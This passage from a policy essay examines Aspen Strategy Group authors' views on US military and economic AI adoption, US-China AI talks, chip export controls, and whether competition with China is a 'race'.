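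A war over Taiwan would also be fought across about a hundred miles of sea, too far for a $500 drone to fly. Petraeus proposes using unmanned boats, submarines and long-range aircraft there, and he accepts that the United States still needs some large platforms. But these systems would cost much more than $500 each, so the saving would be smaller than in Ukraine.

### A worked example: the Navy's mine-hunters

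Douglas Beck and Radha Plumb wrote about AI adoption as Pentagon officials. At the time, Beck ran the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology, and Plumb was the chief digital and AI officer. *DIU and CDAO* (Beck and Plumb, 2025), a version of their piece in the 2024 collection, describes how the Navy fixed a problem with its underwater drones.

The drones hunt for mines using computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. When the Navy moved them to a new location, they began to report mines that weren't there. Engineers use the term distribution shift for this problem, in which a model makes new errors because conditions differ from the data it learned from. A commercial developer would add images from the new location, retrain the model, test it and send out an update. The Pentagon's separate, secure computer networks made this so difficult that staff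 had to fly hard drives between sites, and an update took six months.

DIU, Plumb's office and the Navy held a competition for tools that companies already use to retrain and distribute models. They then tried the tools in a military exercise, which helped cut the update time from six months to a few days. Beck and Plumb do not say how many false alarms remained, so the example is evidence of faster updates but not of better mine detection. Faster updates would still be valuable in a war, when an enemy would be deliberately changing its mines and tactics.

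They expected other parts of the Pentagon to use the same tools, and they set conditions for suppliers. A company should deliver test data with its model so that the Pentagon can check whether an update has broken something that used to work. It should also provide open software connections and let the government get its own data back without difficulty.

Such successes have been small for the Pentagon's size. According to the foreword to Beck's earlier report for CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, DIU passed 17 projects to the wider department in fiscal year 2022. Their contracts allowed for up to $1.3 billion in total, while the department spends more than $800 billion a year.

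### Intelligence, investment and skills

Jennifer Ewbank, the CIA's deputy director for digital innovation until early 2024, made a similar case for the intelligence agencies. Sensors now produce more data than analysts can read. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Ewbank, 2024) describes OSIRIS, a CIA system that uses a large language model to summarise publicly available material and answer questions about it. Officers can ask its chatbot to challenge an assumption or explore another scenario, but OSIRIS does not write the finished analysis. AI can also help officers identify potential sources and work out their daily habits. Ewbank argues that it can't replace human sources, because some secrets exist only in the minds of dictators and terrorists.

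Ewbank warned that agencies that are slow to adopt AI risk "obsolescence and irrelevance". She also made the much stronger claim that reaching AGI before China is a "national security imperative". Her examples do not establish this claim, because an agency can translate and sort documents faster with existing models, whoever builds AGI first. Bengio's warning that a race encourages carelessness applies to her argument about AGI but hardly at all to her argument about adoption.

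Steve Bowsher's contribution to the 2024 collection, "AI and the New World of Security Innovation", was about investment. He runs In-Q-Tel (IQT), a venture capital firm that grew out of the CIA and was an early backer of Anduril and the data company Palantir. In IQT's *National Innovation Policy*, Bowsher and his colleague Sarah Sewall argue that the government once helped to start new industries but now has too much faith in the private sector to do so. In May 2026 he told Axios, in *In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage*, that the firm would make fewer, bigger investments in areas such as autonomy and military supply. Larger investments can carry a company through the long wait for a government contract, but each failure also costs more.

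The group has also published two reports on technical skills. The Aspen Strategy Group's *Re-Engineering American Security* (2023) followed three roundtables and called for a strategy that ties schools and universities to national security needs. The Walton Family Foundation's *Fortifying America's Future* (2024) followed two more roundtables and recommended career paths that begin in school and lead to jobs in AI and five other industries. Such reforms take many years to produce an engineer. Immigration is quicker, and FedScoop reports that Matheny believes the United States depends on it for skilled researchers.

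### Kent Walker on using AI widely

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, extended the case from the government to the whole economy in *AI's Promise for Security and Prosperity* (2024). He asked for regulation that would be "balanced", "aligned" with other democracies and "targeted" at risky uses. He opposed a single AI agency and wanted the bank regulator to handle AI in banking and the drug regulator to handle AI in medicine, with technical advice from a central body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He thought the law should judge developers by whether their methods were reasonable and hold the businesses and people who use a model responsible for misuse they control.

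This division of labour suits ordinary products, since a bank regulator knows far more about lending than a new AI agency would. It works badly for the dangers that led Manuel to propose testing the largest models. If a general-purpose model can help someone make a biological weapon, no single industry's regulator is responsible for that risk, and punishing the user afterwards comes too late. Walker's liability rule would also move some of the cost of misuse from developers such as Google to their customers.

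Walker's contribution to the Aspen Strategy Group's *Meeting China Anew* (2025) is titled "Don't Just Invent the Future. Deploy It." He had made the same case at the Forum that July. Americans have often invented technologies, such as television, that other countries went on to manufacture. Walker drew on *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries rise by spreading a major technology through their whole economy. Using a tool also improves it, because users find faults and new purposes that its inventors missed.

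Google would earn more if more Americans used AI. Its article *AI and the future of national security* also asks the government to simplify how it buys AI and cloud services, which Google sells. But people outside the company make the same argument about widespread use. *Winning the AI Race Isn't About Building Better AI*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points out that Britain began the Industrial Revolution and still lost its lead in manufacturing. The general claim is plausible, and Google's commercial interest does not make it wrong.

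The figures Walker gave at the Forum are less convincing. He cited an Australian study in which the United States led in 60 of 64 critical technologies in 2003, while China now leads in 57. That study counts highly cited research papers, so it measures invention more than use. Walker also said that 200,000 Chinese companies were using AI, which would be less than 1% of the country's tens of millions of companies. His other figure, that about 600 million Chinese people report using AI, is better evidence that the technology has spread.

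American attitudes may be a bigger obstacle than the supply of AI. Mulligan cited a survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which trust in AI was between 30 and 40 per cent in the United States and Britain, and between 70 and 80 per cent in China. *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* suggests that one reason is that Chinese people encounter AI as a robot that brings food to their table or hotel room, while many Americans associate it with loud data centres that raise their electricity bills.

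### Whether speed weakens safeguards

Manuel, Petraeus and Walker appeared together at the Forum on July 18, 2025, and agreed on more than their essays might suggest. Manuel said the Chinese were "eating our lunch" in adopting AI, and praised the Trump administration for its energy. She also warned of a "9/11 of AI", in which someone uses a model to cause physical harm, and a "Chernobyl of AI", in which the technology itself causes the damage. She wanted models tested before release, as Britain's AI Safety Institute was already doing with companies that volunteered.

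These positions are compatible. A test before release delays one model for a while, but an army or a hospital may need years to learn to use it. Most of the delay that Beck and Plumb, Esper and Petraeus complain about comes from purchasing rules, old computer networks and military habit, which a testing law would not affect. Slowness can also be dangerous, as with the mine-hunters, where the old process could leave a known fault uncorrected for six months.

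Walker replied that Google already takes precautions. He said it has teams that try to break its models, and that it once withheld part of its research on recognising speech at a distance because others might use it for surveillance. He admitted that nobody would be perfect. These measures are useful, but the company chooses them and can drop them. Manuel's proposal is meant to correct that weakness.

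Speed and safety do conflict in the case of weapons. Petraeus expects algorithms to pilot most drones, partly because jamming cuts the radio link to a human operator. He said people would move from "in the loop", where they approve each action, to "on the loop", where they set the conditions in advance, and might eventually do little even of that. A military that relies on human approval to prevent mistakes would then lose its main safeguard. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* adds that the important decisions are moving from the drone into software that assigns targets to many weapons at once. Rules that cover only the drone would miss those decisions.

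The day before, Mulligan had called "keeping on doing things the same way" the biggest risk from AI. But she advised the Pentagon to start with military health care, office work and connecting scattered pieces of intelligence rather than warfighting, where models needed more testing. She also wanted the government to see the most capable models before their release, which she said happened only occasionally and often because staff at the companies suggested it.

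Emma Belcher, president of Plowshares, which works to reduce the nuclear threat, asked from the audience about studies in which war games that relied on AI escalated disproportionately to nuclear use. Mulligan did not know the studies but said that a war game OpenAI had just held in Aspen had not ended in nuclear use. A single game is very weak evidence of how often such escalation happens.

Mulligan and Chhabra both praised new Pentagon contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Normally the Pentagon decides what it needs and asks companies to supply it. Under these contracts, the companies would first help the Pentagon work out what AI could do. This is sensible when a buyer doesn't know the technology, but it also lets the companies influence what the Pentagon decides to buy.

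### Adoption by late 2026

Money is no longer the main obstacle for the US military. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the administration asked for $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare in fiscal year 2027, an increase of 24,000 per cent. Petraeus and his co-author Isaac Flanagan warned that the Pentagon could waste the money. They wrote that a drone is only "an asset on a spreadsheet" without trained units, maintenance and a plan for its use.

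They pointed to the Pentagon's Replicator program, which promised thousands of autonomous systems by mid-2025 and delivered hundreds, as Hvylya's *Pentagon's Replicator Program Promises Thousands of Autonomous Systems, Delivers Only Hundreds* reports from their *Foreign Affairs* essay. They blamed the program for concentrating on hardware without working out how autonomous units would fight. In September 2026, Petraeus told an audience at the House of Lords that the Pentagon still lacked strategies to exploit its technology, according to The National's *Ex-CIA chief David Petraeus warns US has technology but no strategy*. The budget request goes a long way towards meeting Brose's demand for many autonomous systems, but the Pentagon has yet to meet Petraeus's demand for a new way of fighting.

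Chhabra said in 2025 that company executives, like military commanders, make large gains with AI when they redesign the work rather than add a chatbot to it. If he is right, the widespread use Walker describes will take more than access to good models.

Walker's case also depends on which country's models people use. Manuel thought in July 2026 that open Chinese models were nearly as good as Anthropic's Mythos, so American companies could have good reason to choose them. A company that becomes more productive with a Chinese model still strengthens the American economy, but its experience and business do less to improve American models. In 2025, responding to an audience question about developing countries, Mulligan worried that people who build on Chinese models also take on the values those models were trained with.

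## How the authors differ on dealing with China

After the 2024 workshop, Allison described American national security specialists as "virtually unanimous" that the United States must stay ahead in AI, and he assumed that Xi Jinping had the same ambition for China. This is one well-connected participant's impression, not a survey, but it fits what Ewbank, Walker and Manuel have argued. Allison himself wrote that the two countries were competing for supremacy in AI, "whatever that means". The group's authors still disagree about whether the United States should negotiate limits with China while it competes, how much technology it should withhold, and whether "race" describes the contest at all.

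### Whether rivals can agree on limits

Allison used the history of nuclear weapons to answer the many American strategists who, he reported, think it futile to discuss AI's dangers with China. Although the United States and the Soviet Union each regarded the other as a mortal threat, they shared an interest in limiting the number of nuclear powers. Each would have liked to be the only one, but both preferred two to several, so they worked, separately and together, to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

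The United States and the Soviet Union also each wanted the other's leaders to keep firm control of their weapons. American engineers developed permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the president's authorisation, and the United States was safer if the Soviet Union had something similar. The two countries signed treaties limiting the number of warheads only after building them for decades. In the Antiballistic Missile Treaty, each side accepted limits on its missile defences because the other did.

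The order of these steps matters because only some of them require verification. A country benefits from securing its own weapons whatever its rival does, and the rival doesn't need to inspect that security. A treaty limiting the number of weapons does need verification, because a country can gain an advantage by cheating. Bengio thought that countries might not even sign an AI treaty without a reliable way to verify it, which they still lacked in 2024. This is a strong objection to treaties, but it applies much less to early steps such as better security at AI laboratories, which each government could take at home.

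Allison compared AI to nuclear weapons but thought the differences were more important than the similarities. Private companies own the leading AI models, so a president who promised restraint would first have to get those companies to agree to it. AI is also advancing much faster than nuclear weapons did between the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb. Diplomats took decades to negotiate the nuclear treaties, and they are unlikely to have that long for AI.

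Allison's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons is weakest on preventing their spread. By his logic, Beijing should want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and smaller states. But Chinese developers let anyone download many of their best models, which Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS (2026) described as "free and customizable alternatives" to closed American ones. No nuclear power in Allison's account gave away its warheads. China may change course as the models become more dangerous, but for now openness brings its companies users around the world.

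### What US-China talks have produced

In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, an early agreement that closely resembled Allison's example of launch control. Mike Pillsbury, a China specialist at the Heritage Foundation, discussed it a year later on a panel with Manuel, the Aspen Security Forum's *The China Challenge* (2025). He gave the Biden administration some credit for raising the idea but said that it "hasn't really come to fruition yet". Pillsbury said both countries' armed forces now use AI in weapon systems. He thinks AI is most dangerous in nuclear forces, but said their commanders believe it could help them tell a real attack from a false alarm, which gives them a reason to want it.

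Talks resumed in 2026. Burns, the former ambassador to China, discussed Trump's May summit with Xi in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump and Xi Didn’t Settle in Beijing, With Nicholas Burns*. He thought the two sides' agreement to discuss the security risks of AI might prove the summit's most important result, though it was the least noticed. He attributed the new urgency to Anthropic's Mythos model, which criminals or terrorists could misuse, and compared the moment to the US-Soviet talks after the Cuban missile crisis.

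In *US-China AI rivalry, part 1*, Li (2026) expected the September talks to cover frontier models, theft of intellectual property and the risks of open-source AI, but thought the meeting would matter more for what it revealed about each government than for any agreement. Former US officials saw a more practical benefit, telling Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that talks on safety would give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses. This would not require a treaty, although China would presumably gain similar insight into the United States.

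In late September the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. These commitments do not limit what either country may build. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical and schedule another exchange for November. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not just superhuman systems. The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported in October that officials were also considering AI cooperation as a possible result of the meeting that Trump and Xi were due to hold in Shenzhen in November.

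An incident channel only helps if someone answers. Burns recalled in the Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with Nicholas Burns* (2025) that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Beijing refused to let its military leaders speak to the US defense secretary or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. His nightmare as ambassador was that two ships or planes would collide and he could not get anyone on the phone. Jane Harman, a former member of Congress, said at the December 2025 panel that Biden and Xi had discussed a hotline that the two countries never really put into operation. The September agreement may also help here, because the two countries promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

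The Aspen Strategy Group lists its Track II dialogues without giving their subjects. The best public account of such talks came from Stephen Biegun, a former deputy secretary of state, who shared the panel with Manuel and Pillsbury. He was about to leave for China with Admiral Mullen for another round of talks between former diplomats and military officers on strategic stability, which means avoiding nuclear war by accident or misunderstanding. Pillsbury considered AI part of that subject. Nobody on the panel identified these as Aspen talks. They had gone on for about three years. Biegun said they would achieve nothing unless officials took them up. People like him can now send their ideas to the official dialogue on AI.

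Allison's argument depends on the United States and China sharing an interest in preventing the spread of dangerous AI. If Beijing stops a Chinese company from releasing a dangerous open model, that would show the shared interest exists, and sceptics should reconsider. A tested method of using chips to check how a country trains its models would address Bengio's concern. But if a serious AI incident occurs and Chinese officials don't respond through the new channel, just as they didn't answer the calls in 2023, Allison's optimism about shared interests will be much harder to defend.

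### Whether denying technology works

Burns wants to negotiate with China and supports trade with it in general, but he would withhold technology with military uses. He opposes separating the American and Chinese economies, which exchanged $642 billion in goods and services in 2024. Bennett and Till, in *Trump should hold the line and block AI chips from Chinese market*, asked him in October 2025 about Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips. Burns said that if a Chinese company bought advanced chips, its government would "reach into" the company and use the chips to modernise the armed forces. He did not think the extra revenue for a few American firms was worth that.

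He gave no example, but the claim is plausible, because a Chinese company can hardly refuse such a demand. It is less clear how much the Chinese armed forces depend on the best chips. Recognising a ship from a drone takes far less computing power than training a frontier model.

Manuel agrees with Burns about chips but favors narrower export controls than Biden's. At the December 2025 panel, she said that allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China was a mistake. She wanted the United States and its allies to deny China only "choke point technologies", such as the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. She thought Chinese language models were "basically neck and neck" with American ones, but that the United States still had a real lead in the most advanced chips. She argued that China would buy American chips for as long as it needed them while working to replace them. She also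 said that a country can do only so much to hobble an opponent, and that most of the work has to be "us running faster".

In July 2026 she wrote about the opposite problem in *China's New Technology Trap*, published in The Wire China. She said the belief that Americans invent and the Chinese copy is out of date. China now leads in open-source AI models, drones, robotics, batteries and several other fields, and American companies have much to learn from it. But Beijing is using the law to keep more of that technology at home. Her two positions are consistent, since a country can guard its best chips and still want access to another country's batteries. But they show why denying technology to others is risky for a country that no longer leads in every field.

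Leland Miller, who runs the data firm China Beige Book, makes this the centre of his analysis in "The U.S.-China Trade War Is Dead. Long Live the Supply Chain War," his piece in the 2025 collection. He said in FreightWaves' *China expert Miller* that the two countries are really fighting over who controls supply chains and the choke points for critical products. China used one of those choke points in 2025 when it required export licences for rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors and electronics. Pillsbury gave Beijing "an A-plus" for the move, which he said had flabbergasted the Americans. Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in NCAFP's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026) that the truce that followed depends on each government knowing how much the other can still hurt it.

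In *The China Economic Challenge* (2025), his essay for the collection, the economist and former treasury secretary Lawrence Summers drew a more cautious lesson from the same facts. He argued that no country can make itself invulnerable to a cut in supplies, just as none can to nuclear attack. He recommended "resilient interdependence", in which countries have varied suppliers and emergency capacity but still need each other enough to discourage both sides from reckless acts. On this view, Miller's choke points are a danger to be managed, but they also help keep the peace.

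Summers worried most about a China that feels trapped. China has impressive technology but a weak economy. Births have fallen by about half since 2016, private wealth is leaving the country, and productivity growth has slowed almost to zero. He supported controls on the most sensitive technologies with military uses, but thought it dangerous to declare AI the defining technology of the century while shutting China out of it. He recalled a museum in Tokyo that presents economic containment as a driving force behind Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor.

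Summers rightly called the analogy imperfect. The 1941 oil embargo threatened to stop the navy Japan already had, whereas a chip ban slows what China might build later and leaves it time to make its own chips. Summers and Burns also disagree less than it seems, since both would withhold some technology and they differ over how much of AI to include.

US policy has moved away from Burns and Manuel's position. Biden banned sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but it later allowed them for a 15 per cent fee, according to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. In December it announced that it would approve sales of the H200, as Chris McGuire explained at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing the next day. Manuel noted that Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips were better than the H200.

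Supporters of the sale hoped that American competition would weaken Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei in their home market. Within days, David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, doubted that this would work. "They're rejecting our chips," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *US says China outfoxing it by rejecting Nvidia chips* (2025). If Sacks was right, Manuel had judged correctly that China would not stay dependent on American technology. But Burns's policy of refusing to sell the chips would also achieve less than Burns hoped, because China would not be buying them anyway.

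In December 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the leading American ones, and the American companies had stronger models that they had not released. This gap does not settle whether the chip controls have worked. Burns could argue that China would have caught up if it had been able to buy the chips, while a critic could argue that four years of controls have slowed China by only a few months. The controls may affect how widely a country can use AI more than how good its best model is. The hundreds of thousands of automated researchers that Bengio describes would all need chips to run on, so a country with an equally good model but far fewer chips would get much less work out of it.

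Denying China advanced chips may also make arms control harder, because Bengio's idea of verifying treaties through AI chips depends on having few suppliers. *Graham Allison at Davos*, Geopolitechs' summary of a panel that included Allison, notes that restrictions have sometimes pushed Chinese firms to innovate faster. If restrictions lead China to make its own advanced chips, a future treaty will have to cover factories that only Beijing can inspect.

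Burns and Manuel would have good reason to reconsider if Chinese factories began making enough comparable chips, or if the Chinese armed forces turned out not to need better chips than they already have. Summers would have less reason for his fear if Washington tightened the controls and Beijing still continued trade and AI talks. The calmer relations of 2026 don't show whether Beijing would do so, because they followed a loosening of the controls.

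### Whether "race" is the right word

Biegun used the image of a race when he told the December panel that a country can win by tripping up its competitor or by outrunning it, and Manuel took up the comparison. According to the Aspen Security Forum, Talal Al Kaissi of G42 compared export controls to defence in sport at the Forum in July 2026 and said that nobody wins a race on defence alone. His company builds data centres abroad with American chips, so he has an interest in fewer restrictions.

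The fullest criticism of the word comes from outside the Strategy Group. In October 2024, Aspen Digital and the London think tank Chatham House brought together more than 50 American and British officials and experts, which led to Aspen Digital's February 2025 report, *Strategic Reorientation on A.I. Competition with China*. Participants who had worked on nuclear disarmament warned that treating AI as a winner-take-all security contest could prevent cooperation on its dangers, as military competition had once held back nuclear safety.

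At the London meeting, some participants said bluntly that Britain could not outcompete China in developing AI. They preferred to look for a "common cause" with it on safety. One said the task was "not about racing" but about turning inward to problems at home. Participants at the Washington meeting asked what would make a race with China "worth winning" and answered with domestic policies: retraining for workers, help for small businesses, a federal privacy law and cheaper housing near technology companies. People who trust AI and benefit from it are more likely to use it, and Walker also sees wider use as the way to national strength.

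This is a useful correction, but the organisers had built part of the conclusion into the meetings. They set national security aside in Washington because others were already discussing it, so participants could hardly have concluded that military competition was the main issue. The report also uses some of the language it criticises, ending its Washington chapter with the hope that America will "outcompete" and "outlast" authoritarian rivals.

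The authors in the 2025 collection mostly describe competition with China as longer and less orderly than a race. Rice, Burns and Manuel wrote in their introduction that they wanted to question "our conventional assumptions" about China. The Aspen Strategy Group lists eleven pieces after that introduction, and only Walker's has AI in its title.

Elizabeth Economy, a China specialist at the Hoover Institution, wrote "America First, China Strategy Last". She has criticised both parties' policies. According to PolicyEd, she considers Biden's policy strong on competition but too narrow. She wanted the United States to decide what kind of global leadership it seeks, whether to reduce its dependence on China or separate from it, and what it can offer poorer countries. Faster progress in AI would not settle these questions. Economy therefore has more in common with the Washington participants than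 with Biegun, although she takes the rivalry for granted.

Anne Neuberger's essay is titled "China Is Winning the Cyberwar", but its subtitle calls for a new strategy of deterrence, which a country has to maintain indefinitely. Allison, who has questioned what supremacy in AI means, contributed twenty questions that he called "simplistic, inconvenient, and/or heretical".

The historian Odd Arne Westad departs furthest from the idea of a two-country race. He thinks the present resembles the years before 1914 more than the Cold War, with several great powers, deep mistrust and unclear aims. In CSIS's *The Growing Risk of Great Power War*, he adds that fast technological change and poor communication in a crisis make war more likely. AI is one of several sources of danger. According to a review published by the Lowy Institute, he also advises China and other rising powers that slow change would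 serve them better than quick gains at America's expense.

If Westad is right, Allison's nuclear precedent is less reassuring. Biegun told the December panel that Washington and Moscow learned to manage their rivalry through near misses and terrible misunderstandings, including the Cuban missile crisis. The powers of 1914 had no such experience, and the United States and China have had little of it with AI. Burns would like the two countries to start talking before they face a similar crisis.

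Whether "race" is the right word depends largely on whether an early lead in AI lasts. So far, rivals have caught up quickly. By Manuel's estimate, open Chinese models had nearly matched Mythos within about three months of its announcement. If that pattern continues, Economy and the Aspen Digital participants are right to look beyond who is ahead this month. But AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research. If the American lead grows from months to years as a result, the race will have something like a finish line, and Bengio's warning that everyone could lose will apply to the leading country too.
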